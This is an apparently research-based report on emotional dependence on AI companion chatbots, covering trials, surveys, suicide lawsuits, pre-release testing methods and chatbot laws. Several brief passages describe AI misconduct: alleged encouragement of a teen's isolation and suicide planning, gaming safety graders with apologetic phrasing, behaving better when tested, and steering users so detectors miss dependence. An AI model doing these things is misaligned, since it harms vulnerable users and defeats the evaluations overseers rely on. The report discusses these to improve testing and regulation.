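These results concern lost human contact, not emotional dependence. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the break they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking an AI. Small exchanges like these are part of how people stay in touch. In exploratory analyses, people who socialised more after the first week tended to be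 less lonely after the second, which fits the explanation that lost contact matters.

The study probably also excluded dependent users, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone like Daniel, who reinstalled his app within hours of deleting it, might well have declined. The effect on people who confide in a chatbot every night could be larger or smaller, or could be reversed if the chatbot is their main comfort.

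Even the results for practical users warrant caution. Participants knew how long their break from AI would last, and those facing two weeks may have made a point of seeing friends. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, perhaps because the two-week group stood to earn $80 for complying and the others less than $6. The researchers got similar estimates when they weighted the results to correct for this difference. Around a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used AI during them, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

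If the effect is real, rules aimed only at companionship would not be enough. Product B's 400 million users could lose some human contact just by asking it about recipes and spreadsheets, and removing its pet names and declarations of feeling would not prevent that.

### Comfort and relief

The clearest benefit of AI companions is short-term relief from loneliness. De Freitas describes experiments in which people felt less lonely right after talking to an AI companion. It helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. Feeling heard explained most of the relief. Participants who used a companion every day for a week felt relief each time, but it did not accumulate across sessions.

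This is compatible with the null result for Replika. A conversation, like a good film, can make someone less lonely for an evening without changing how lonely they feel three weeks later. The brief relief still has value, though it can also start a habit.

How much a companion chatbot helps depends on what the person would otherwise do. In another study that De Freitas cites, exchanging daily texts with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. The comparison was not quite even, because the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. The result still suggests that a university or care home should consider putting people in touch with one another before it buys companion chatbots. That advice is less useful to someone who has tried and failed to find company.

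Some evidence suggests benefits over longer periods. Over six weeks, college students who used a companion app improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who were not given it. They also became less lonely and felt more connected to their university. Because the app was designed to support well-being, these results may not hold for a romantic character sold by subscription.

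*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes therapeutic chatbots, which deliver a structured health or mental health programme, from open-ended companions. Li and colleagues reviewed 58 sources published up to January 2026 and found the strongest evidence of benefit for therapeutic chatbots, some of which reduce symptoms in the short term. They describe the evidence that open-ended companions produce a sustained reduction in loneliness as still emerging. A maker of Product A could not fairly cite the therapeutic trials, because its product does not deliver such a programme.

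The most serious reported benefit of companion apps is suicide prevention. In a survey of students who used Replika, also cited by De Freitas, 3% said that the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. This result can't be reliably extended to Product A's two million users, of whom 3% would be 60,000 people. Nobody can know what the students would have done without the app, and a survey of users leaves out anyone who quit in distress or died. Still, the students' accounts deserve to be taken seriously. A regulator who counts only the harms of companions would be assuming that these users would have found help elsewhere.

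### Surveys of people who chose a companion

Surveys can reach people who sought out a companion and stayed for years, whom trials of volunteers miss.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had made chatbots a bigger part of their daily lives at the first survey were more likely at the second to use them for companionship and tell them personal things. This fits the drift from casual use to confiding, but 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI altogether.

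The paper's subtitle says that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being, but the evidence is weaker than that word implies. Chatbot use at the start of the study had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. The link was indirect. People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to be heavy users at the second survey too, and heavy users at that point had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with others in person.

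Researchers estimate an indirect link from chatbot use to well-being, through time with people, by multiplying its two steps. At the second survey, each additional standard deviation of chatbot use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation less time with people was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplied together, these give a tiny difference in well-being, between 0.02 and 0.03 standard deviations lower. The direction of the link is also uncertain because the researchers measured all three in the same survey. Less time with people could have led to more chatbot use, for example if someone fell out with friends and had more free evenings to spend on Character.AI. The 743 people who did not return for the second survey could also have fared better or worse than those who did.

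In a survey in Guangzhou, China, older adults who used AI for companionship were less lonely than similar non-users, but users who depended on it more were lonelier. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over, of whom 168 used AI for companionship. These users scored 1.2 points lower on a short loneliness scale than non-users with similar health, households and digital circumstances. The difference was 1.6 points among people with few friends and relatives to turn to, and 0.7 points among the better connected. Among users, each extra point on a dependence scale was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, even between people who used AI equally often.

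These results are compatible because one compares users with non-users and the other compares users with each other. Together, they imply very roughly that a user who scored about 1.5 points above average on dependence would be as lonely as someone who didn't use AI for company. The dependence scale covered distress when the chatbot was unavailable and difficulty limiting conversations, so it came close to measuring separation distress and compulsive use. A study that recorded only hours of use would have missed the difference.

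Like Gallup's survey of young people, this one can't establish cause. The most isolated people may be the least likely to try a companion, and the loneliest users may come to depend on one because they have nobody else. The participants also weren't a random sample of older people in the city.

People can also feel close to an AI and still be lonely. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 American and British adults who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it mainly as a tool to those with an intimate bond. The closer the bond, the more people felt cared for and connected, but general loneliness differed only weakly between the groups. Like the Guangzhou survey, the study measured people only once, so it can't show what would happen to the closest group without their AI.

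### The Garcia and Raine cases

Lawsuits have brought much graver harms to public attention than any of these studies measured. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide as a result of extensive and intimate conversations with the platform's chatbots (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

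The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that the federal court in Florida then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. By October, Harrison Dupré was describing the case as settled. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that the companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court documents did not disclose the terms. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, and is seeking a buyer. Neither the settlement nor the bankruptcy filing is a finding of fault, and no court decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

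In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of the general-purpose assistant ChatGPT, over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, that it became his closest confidant, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. The status of the case since then is unconfirmed.

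Other suits have followed, and their claims are also allegations. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI in a single week of October 2026. One of that month's private suits, which Tech Justice Law (2026) helped bring, concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

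Individual cases can provide evidence that a trial with a thousand volunteers can't. Chat logs, if authentic and complete, record what a chatbot told a person in crisis, and a single exchange can be enough to prove that a safeguard can fail. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which may reveal whether staff knew of a danger and what they did about it. Trials also usually miss rare disasters. If a product contributed to one death per 100,000 users, a trial of 1,000 people would have about a 1% chance of including such a death.

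A case can't provide a rate, or a reliable account of what would have happened without the chatbot. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. Among a billion chatbot users with that ordinary risk, about 90,000 would die in a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would leave behind conversations, some of which might look damning and others caring. Replika users who credit the app with saving their lives also can't show what would have happened without it, so the two kinds of account can't be combined into a net effect. A verdict wouldn't settle the net effect either, because a jury decides whether one company is legally responsible for one person's death, and a product can be defective even if it helps most of its users.

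Cases like these are most useful to a release standard as a list of failures to test for. A provider can test whether its chatbot discourages a distressed user from confiding in a parent, even before anyone knows how often this leads to a death.

### Causes, associations and the gap on minors

The causal findings are narrower than the claims made in public debate. A conversation with an AI companion can relieve loneliness for a while, and giving up AI assistants for two weeks made adults who mostly used them for practical tasks slightly less lonely. So far, heavy use and dependence have only been correlated with loneliness, and long-term companionship with lower well-being. No trial has shown that emotional dependence itself damages people's lives. Researchers can't ethically set out to make people dependent, so the best evidence may come from helping dependent users cut down and seeing whether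 their lives improve. Effects that take years to appear are also unknown, because none of the interventions in the three trials lasted longer than 28 days.

Researchers know least about minors. The trial of Replika enrolled nobody under 18, the average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial was 40, and the Guangzhou survey covered only people aged 60 and over. Research on teenagers mostly measures how they use AI. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily. A third had chosen an AI over a person to discuss something important or serious, and 18% used companions to practise social interaction.

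Those figures could describe a benefit or a harm. A shy 14-year-old who rehearses an apology with a chatbot might then apologize to the friend, or might feel that the matter is settled and never do it. Results from adults aren't enough to determine which. An adult who sees friends a little less for a month already knows how to keep a friendship going, while a teenager may be missing the quarrels and reconciliations from which people learn this. Teenagers may also gain more than adults from a private place to ask embarrassing questions.

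Asking teenagers to take a break from their chatbots, as Zhao and colleagues asked adults to do, would be easier to justify than assigning a companion chatbot to a child who had never used one. With consent from the teenagers and their parents, researchers could compare a two-week break with a one-day break and measure mood and time with friends. They would have to exclude or closely supervise anyone who relied on the chatbot in a crisis, since a sudden break could be dangerous. But parents and regulators most need evidence about those teenagers, so even with a well-run trial, researchers would need clinical follow-up to study the most difficult cases.

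## How to measure dependence before release

Before releasing a chatbot, a provider can look for emotional dependence in four ways. It can score single replies, run long conversations with simulated users, classify real conversations from early users, and give questionnaires to people in a trial. It makes sense to start with the first two, which are cheap and involve no people, because the provider can retrain a model that fails them before anybody has confided in it. These two tests can show that a chatbot encourages dependence, but because they measure only the chatbot's behaviour, a pass doesn't establish that its users will avoid becoming dependent.

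### Scoring single replies

The simplest test gives the model a prepared conversation and checks its next reply against a written policy. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs on new models, alongside suicide and self-harm. It confirmed the change in the GPT-5.1 system card, the safety report published with the model. If a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, for example, OpenAI wants the model to respond kindly, explain that it can't replace other people, and ask what makes these conversations feel easier.

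OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first results. Another language model checked the replies for content that breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 50.7%, and the October version 97.6%. This probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly. Replies vary between attempts, so some of the August failures may have been due to chance, and an equally good model would have done better on the same cases. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its policy on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

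Psychiatrists and psychologists also judged 507 replies to difficult conversations about emotional reliance, and found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's announcement gives only this relative change, which could mean a fall from 50% to 29% or from 5% to 2.9%. Across emotional reliance and two other topics, the clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Two people who labelled half the replies undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time. Since the clinicians disagreed about roughly one reply in four, the automated score of 97.6% is better evidence that the model follows OpenAI's policy than that clinicians would approve of nearly all its replies.

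A test that checks one reply at a time can catch a chatbot that claims to understand the user better than friends do, or makes the user feel guilty for leaving. It misses harm that builds up through repetition. A kind reply to a user after a bad evening would pass, and so would a similar reply on each of the next hundred evenings, even if together they made the user dependent on the chatbot.

Providers can also test whether a chatbot's replies support the user's own thinking or shift coping, emotional regulation and decisions to the model. Vector Institute's *When AI helps too much* describes a benchmark for this. It might flag a chatbot that told a user whether to take a job, even if the reply contained no affection. The benchmark does not diagnose users.

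A provider could pass a single-reply test by adding cautious phrases to an otherwise unsafe chatbot. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites research in which superficial features, particularly apologetic language, shifted AI judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. Product A's character might therefore get a good score by mentioning the user's friends after every declaration of love. A chatbot could also pass by refusing to discuss feelings, which would leave a distressed user without help. The test should therefore include conversations in which comfort is the right response.

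Prepared conversations also represent ordinary use poorly, because providers usually choose difficult ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a partial solution called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes past conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes the last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then estimates how often the new model would break each policy after release. When OpenAI tried this with GPT-5.5, the estimated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2.

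Deployment simulation has weaknesses for measuring emotional dependence, though. OpenAI warns that the method's automated labels may be less precise for rare behaviours. The method also replaces only the final reply of a past conversation, so it can't show how the conversation would have gone with the new model from the start. A company launching its first chatbot has no past conversations to use.

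### Long conversations with simulated users

A provider can test a whole conversation by having a second language model play the user and a third model grade the conversation. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for suicide risk. Clinicians wrote ten characters with different levels of risk, and each character had five conversations with the chatbot. The grader judged whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, responded appropriately, validated the user's feelings and kept safe boundaries. A similar test for dependence could include a character who gradually stops seeing friends.

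Belli and colleagues had 15 clinicians check an early version. The clinicians rated the simulated users as realistic, at 4.1 out of 5 on average. The automated grader's ratings matched the clinicians' only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the criterion, and tended to be more lenient. The clinicians also disagreed with each other, so not every mismatch was the grader's error. The chatbots' scores were already close to the maximum, which makes it hard to tell a good model from a better one.

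OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance with simulated users, which respond to what the model writes and try to provoke a bad reply. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports a score of 96.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.9% for the model it replaced. The difference was not statistically significant, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users. The new model did significantly worse on simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI again saw no matching increase with real users. OpenAI says it will investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

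A model can score well per message and still fail in many conversations. A model that complies 98.9% of the time has about a 20% chance of at least one violation in 20 replies, if failures are independent. At 96.1%, the chance is 55%. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures, and OpenAI's test conversations are much harder than typical ones. Still, a release standard should measure how many conversations contain a violation, because a provider could improve its score per message by adding small talk to the test.

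The August card also reports a test for users under 18, for whom OpenAI sets stricter limits. It trains its models not to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1% on emotional reliance in this test, compared with 93.7% for its predecessor, again not a significant difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both the under-18 test and the simulated conversations. OpenAI cautions that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because the policies, graders and test conversations change. A regulator therefore can't set a single pass mark, such as 95%, for every company's own test.

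Models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of Astra's alignment tests, which cover behavior such as deception and ignoring restrictions. It could affect tests of emotional reliance too, especially if the simulated user writes more neatly or dramatically than a real one.

Outside researchers have used simulated users to compare models from several companies. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started with 18 real cases of psychological harm, three of which involved addiction. They varied the user's age, gender and income to produce 2,160 scenarios, then ran each one on four models, generating 157,054 turns. In the addiction scenarios, the user progresses from excessive use to failed attempts to quit and then to severe impairment. Across all six kinds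 of harm, an automated grader judged that 37% of the replies it classified made harm more likely.

That figure is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often chatbots harm people. The researchers built the user's decline into the scenarios, so the study tests how models respond to addiction and can't show whether they cause it. The grader also scored each reply without the earlier conversation, so it was likely to miss replies that are harmful only because they repeat a pattern. GPT-5 wrote the scenarios, was one of the four models tested, and belongs to the same family as the grader, GPT-5-mini.

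Average scores can hide the worst part of a conversation. Keeman and Keeman tested three OpenAI models on 14 scripted conversations of ten turns each, including one with a user seeking romance and another with a teenager who wanted an AI friend. They scored all 2,100 replies with their own automated tool. GPT-4o averaged 8.4 out of 10 for detecting a crisis, but in a scenario about a minor who self-harmed, it scored 3.6 in the early turns when the user was disclosing the problem. All three models averaged above 9.8 for keeping appropriate boundaries, so this measure barely distinguished them.

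Fixing one problem can also make dependence worse. *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, from the therapist's newsletter epachesky, describes simulated tests in which some changes reduced openly harmful replies "at the cost of promoting emotional dependence". A chatbot might promote dependence by responding to every crisis so attentively that the user sees no reason to call anyone else. Providers should therefore report dependence separately from other mental health risks.

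Even a perfect simulated conversation leaves out most of what matters about dependence, because a simulated user can't lose touch with friends or lie awake wanting to open the app.

### Classifying real conversations

A provider can collect real conversations from a limited trial or an earlier version of its product, with the users' consent. The most detailed scheme for classifying these conversations is the Taxonomy of Relational Risks, for which Nguyen and colleagues derived 14 behaviours relevant to dependence from 44 earlier papers and 35 kinds of relational harm from another 69.

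At least three annotators independently labelled each of the 114 Replika and Character.AI conversations, and a label stayed only if a majority agreed. Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three open models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) could find the same behaviours. They ran the models locally so that the conversations never went to an outside company. The models judged one user message at a time, with up to five turns before and after it for context.

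The table lists all 14 behaviours, how many conversations each appeared in, and the best detector's F1 score. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged messages that show the behaviour, with recall (*R*), the share of real cases that the detector finds. The formula is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and a perfect score is 1.

| Behaviour | What the user does | Conversations (of 114) | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
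| Genuine companion | Treats the AI as a friend or partner, or as having feelings | 58 | 0.70 |
| Sharing private life | Discloses personal matters such as health, family or money troubles | 35 | 0.85 |
| Parasocial trust | Seeks or accepts the AI's advice on personal matters | 22 | 0.91 |
| Emotional dependence | Relies on the AI for comfort, relief or closeness | 16 | 0.78 |
| Emotional deference | Lets the AI judge their feelings or make important personal decisions | 13 | 0.93 |
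| Emotional contagion | Takes on a mood from the AI's words or tone | 9 | 0.91 |
| Role distress | Gets upset when the AI departs from its expected character | 8 | 0.77 |
| Distress after conflict | Feels hurt or rejected by the AI | 6 | 0.78 |
| Exclusivity claims | Describes the AI as uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 5 | 0.96 |
| No need for others | Has less desire for human company because of the AI | 5 | 0 |
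| Feeling less alone | Uses the AI to fill a gap in human contact | 4 | 1.00 |
| Identity integration | Treats the AI as part of who they are | 3 | 0.91 |
| Attachment distress | Fears or grieves the loss of the AI, or a change in it | 2 | 0.96 |
| Compulsive return | Keeps coming back despite trying to stop | 1 | 0 |

Nguyen and colleagues count any reliance on the AI for comfort as emotional dependence, so the behaviour they describe is, on its own, closer to ordinary emotional reliance.

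At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of users' messages (1,243 of 12,726). Five conversations contained 61% of those messages, while the typical conversation with any of the behaviours had four such messages. A provider that reported only the average would obscure the few people whose conversations were full of warning signs.

Nguyen and colleagues found observable harm in 10.5% of conversations (12 cases), but some of it was mild, such as a short chat that became tense because the user and the character had different senses of humour. The most common labels were negative emotions (37 instances), dependency (19) and anger (14). Because dependency is counted as a harm, some of the overlap between behaviours and harms follows from the definitions.

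#### Why patterns should predict harm better than single messages

Most of the behaviours are too common to indicate harm by themselves. Users treated the AI as a genuine companion in 58 conversations, but only 12 conversations contained observable harm. Even if all 12 were among those 58 conversations, at least 79% of the 58 would have shown no harm. Flagging this behaviour would mostly identify people who are merely friendly to a chatbot.

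Signs of dependence are more informative in combination than alone. One woman asked a character for advice about her boyfriend and warned that she would hold it responsible if they broke up and things went badly. She also told it she was sad to be venting to an AI because she felt she had nobody else. Asking for advice or feeling lonely one evening would be unremarkable, but she was deferring to the character while feeling that she had no other support. Repetition also matters, because a user who says once that only the chatbot understands them may have had a bad day, but probably means it if they say it every night for two months.

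This is a good argument, but nobody has yet tested its prediction. Nguyen and colleagues found behaviours and harms in the same conversations, which can't establish that one leads to the other. Many of the records were also short, and half of the 63 people whose chats had usable timestamps had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less. To test whether the behaviours predict harm, researchers would have to follow users for months and measure the harm separately.

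#### What the detectors missed

The models met the researchers' standard, an F1 of at least 0.70 on the behaviour itself, for 12 of the 14 behaviours. They failed completely on the other two, compulsive return and users' reduced need for other people, which are among the clearest signs of compulsive and exclusive use. A provider could therefore truthfully advertise that its monitoring covers 12 of 14 behaviours while missing much of what defines dependence.

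The failures partly reflect a lack of examples, since the two behaviours occurred only six times in total. The lack of examples also makes some of the successes uncertain. The perfect score for feeling less alone, for instance, comes from seven messages in four conversations.

A chatbot could also make dependence harder to detect. Suppose Product B learns to change the subject whenever someone calls it their only friend. Users would stop writing this, and the detector would find less exclusivity, even if they opened the app just as often and still phoned nobody. A provider should therefore compare the text of conversations with records of use, such as repeated late-night sessions or accounts that users delete and reopen.

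### Questionnaires in a human trial

People often tell each other about a loss of control that they don't mention to the chatbot. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed posts in two Reddit communities about AI risks and chatbot addiction. They classified 176 posts as mainly about addiction, dependency or displaced relationships, and 153 as mainly about relapse, recovery and support. The communities attract people with these concerns, so the counts can't show how common the problems are. But Nguyen and colleagues found compulsive return in only one message across all the conversations they studied, which suggests that transcripts are a poor source of evidence for it.

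A provider can use a questionnaire to ask whether users have tried to cut down, lost sleep or cancelled plans. If it uses the LLM-D12, it should report the scores for task dependence and relationship dependence separately. For example, a programmer who can't work without a chatbot and a widower who can't get through an evening without one might have the same total score, but only the widower's relationship score would suggest emotional dependence.

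To learn whether the chatbot caused a change, the provider needs to give the questionnaire to users and a comparison group before and after a period of use. The study should also include a planned break, because people who can open a chatbot whenever they like may not know how much they would miss it. This may be why separation distress in the Kirk trials rose mostly in the final week. Questioning participants on the second day without the chatbot, and recording whether they tried to use it, would test for compulsion more directly than asking them to imagine being without it.

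The simplest way to make a harmful product look safe in such a trial is to report only the average. If the scores of 20 people in a trial of 1,000 each rise by two points on a five-point scale and nobody else's changes, the average rises by just 0.04 points. A provider could also recruit people with little interest in companionship, end the trial before habits form, or exclude dropouts from the results. A release standard can prevent much of this by requiring the provider to name its questionnaire in advance and report how many people got substantially worse. Since dependence has no agreed clinical cut-off, the standard would have to define "substantially" itself.

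Questionnaires also depend on participants' honesty and self-knowledge. Somebody who has stopped seeing friends may sincerely answer that nothing is wrong. Collecting transcripts from the same participants therefore helps. The provider can then check whether its detector flags the people who report trouble, and estimate how often it flags people who are fine. Nguyen and colleagues could compare their detectors only with annotators' labels, which is a weaker check.

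### False alarms and automatic intervention

Even a good detector is usually wrong about individual users when dependence is rare. Take the earlier example, in which 0.15% of users are dependent and a detector catches 90% of them, but suppose that it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else instead of 0.1%. Among a million users, it still finds 1,350 dependent users, but it now also flags 9,985 of the 998,500 who aren't dependent. The probability that a flagged user is dependent is therefore

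1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%.

For Product B, with 400 million weekly users, the detector would correctly flag 540,000 people, wrongly flag almost 4 million, and miss 60,000 dependent users. For half its flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.14%. A stricter detector would have a lower false-alarm rate but would probably also miss more of the people who need help. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in its own monitoring, where it accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

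The result varies greatly with how common dependence is. If 5% of Product A's two million users were dependent, about 83% of the users the same detector flagged would be dependent. A provider therefore can't assume that a detector that works on a companion app, or in a test with many positive examples, will work on a general-purpose assistant.

The F1 scores in the table have this problem, because Nguyen and colleagues tested their detectors on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour. In such a set, a detector that finds 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2.5% of other messages has a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.90. Emotional deference occurred in about 0.7% of users' messages in the full collection. At that rate, the same detector's precision would fall to about 20%.

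A single automated flag should not lead a provider to restrict someone's account or contact a relative. In the Product B example, nearly nine in ten of the people affected would not be dependent, and some would lose a helpful source of comfort. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a high-stakes response. Gently asking whether the user has talked to anyone else is easier to defend because a mistake would do much less harm.

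Requiring a second flag makes the result more reliable, but how much more depends on why the detector makes mistakes. If its errors were random, a second check a week later would flag 90% of the dependent users again, but only 1% of the users flagged by mistake. About 92% of people flagged twice would then be dependent. But many mistakes would recur, since someone who writes affectionately to everybody will do so next week too. If a fifth of the users flagged by mistake were flagged again, only 38% of people flagged twice would be dependent.

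False alarms also make it harder to compare two versions of a chatbot before release. Suppose a new version doubles the share of dependent users from 0.15% to 0.3%. The number of users flagged per million rises from 11,335 to 12,670, an increase of only 12%. A small change in how users write could produce the same increase, or conceal it. Human reviewers could detect the difference by checking 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users from each version. If they judged correctly, they would find about 120 dependent users with the old version and 210 with the new one.

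## What chatbot laws already require

No law in force in the EU or the United States in December 2026 appears to require a provider to measure emotional dependence, though a provider could run all of these tests before release. US chatbot laws mostly require features, such as a notice that the user is talking to an AI. Regulators can punish a provider under the EU's ban on manipulative AI, but the ban doesn't specify a test. From July 2027, California will require a risk assessment before release, and the European Commission has proposed requiring one in the EU.

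A provider with a release date can add a notice in an afternoon without learning anything about its product. A risk assessment takes longer, but it might reveal that the chatbot isn't ready. If the only legal pressure is the threat of a fine or lawsuit, the provider decides for itself how much testing is prudent.

| Law | Chatbots covered | Age group | Main duties | Evidence before release | Enforcement | Date of effect |
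|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | All AI systems | All ages | No manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | None specified | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | February 2025 |
| New York's first companion law | Chatbots that sustain a relationship | All ages | AI notices, crisis protocol | Crisis protocol only | Attorney general | November 2025 |
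| California SB 243 | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | All ages, with extra duties for known minors | AI notices, crisis protocol, break reminders for minors | Crisis protocol only | Lawsuits by people harmed | January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | As SB 243 | Under 18, or age not determined | Safety policy, crisis response, protective default settings | Provider's own risk assessment | Independent audits, among other means | January 2027, but July 2027 for most duties |
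| New York S9051B | Most conversational AI | Under 18, or age not checked | Twelve categories of features barred | None | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation | Signed October 2026, date of effect unconfirmed |
| EU KIDS Act (proposal) | Companions and general chatbots | Under 18, or age not established | No design likely to create emotional dependencies, limits on memory | Provider's own risk assessment | AI Act authorities | Not yet law |
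| China's rules on human-like AI (draft) | Services that simulate a human personality | All ages, with extra duties for minors | Reminders, intervention when users become dependent | Security assessment | Cyberspace regulator | Draft of December 2025, final date unconfirmed |

### Notices and crisis protocols in twelve US states

New York's first companion law and California's SB 243 both require a provider to disclose that its chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. When a provider knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires it to take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content and to remind the user every three hours to take a break, as Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026).

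SB 243 bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator maintains a suicide protocol, according to CalMatters' summary of the law. This is a condition of release, but an operator can meet it by writing and publishing a procedure, without first showing that the chatbot follows that procedure in a long conversation with someone in crisis.

Ten more states have since passed companion laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compared all twelve at the start of September 2026. Only the New York, California and Hawaii laws were in effect then, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require disclosure and a crisis protocol. Ten have stricter rules for minors that typically target sexual content, rewards for engagement and emotional manipulation. Several also forbid chatbots from posing as mental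 health professionals.

The laws differ most in which chatbots they cover. Most cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. Hawaii's law has no such exceptions, so a shop there would need to check whether its parcel-tracking bot is covered.

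Connecticut comes closest to requiring evidence. Its law forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A provider that hasn't tested its product would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. But the law doesn't specify a test, so the provider learns whether its testing was adequate only if someone challenges it.

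These laws protect adults much less. Daniel, who is 41, would see notices that his chatbot is an AI, which he already knows, and would get a referral to a crisis line if he wrote about suicide. Most of the rules on manipulation and dependence would not apply to him.

### Risk assessment in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. The state Senate had passed the bill 39–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The law replaces SB 243's rules for minors with a longer set, most of which applies from 1 July 2027.

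An operator that allows children to use its chatbot must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified version. According to Eichen and Leong, it must consider physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must also describe how it has reduced the risks, publish a child safety policy and submit to independent audits. It must keep memory of past conversations off by default for children. If there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the operator must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

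That list of harms does not name emotional dependence. A provider could assess it as severe psychological harm, or could leave it out after deciding that a teenager who has stopped phoning friends is not severely harmed. Similarly, a provider that only made its chatbot warmer might not regard the update as substantial, even though the Kirk trials found that a chatbot's manner alone can affect attachment.

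The provider carries out the assessment itself, and the law doesn't require a regulator's approval before release, so the audits are important. In *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*, Brinsa (2026) contrasts them with the policies and principles that companies have published until now, which did not describe how their systems behaved in private conversations. An early version of the bill provided for annual audits and allowed public prosecutors and harmed children to sue, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*. The final law may differ on these points.

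Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, they will mostly rely on an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system. On the web they will need another method, and asking users their age won't be enough under the state's proposed regulations.

Product B would probably count as a companion chatbot in California, even though its maker sells it for work and study, because it has memory and can respond to a user's social needs. If its maker admits teenagers, it must assess the risks. Product C falls under an exception for customer service. The maker of Product A, the romantic app and the product most likely to make adults dependent, could avoid the risk assessment by excluding minors. It would then only need to check ages and publish how it does so, the lightest duties for any companion chatbot in the state.

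### Barred features in New York

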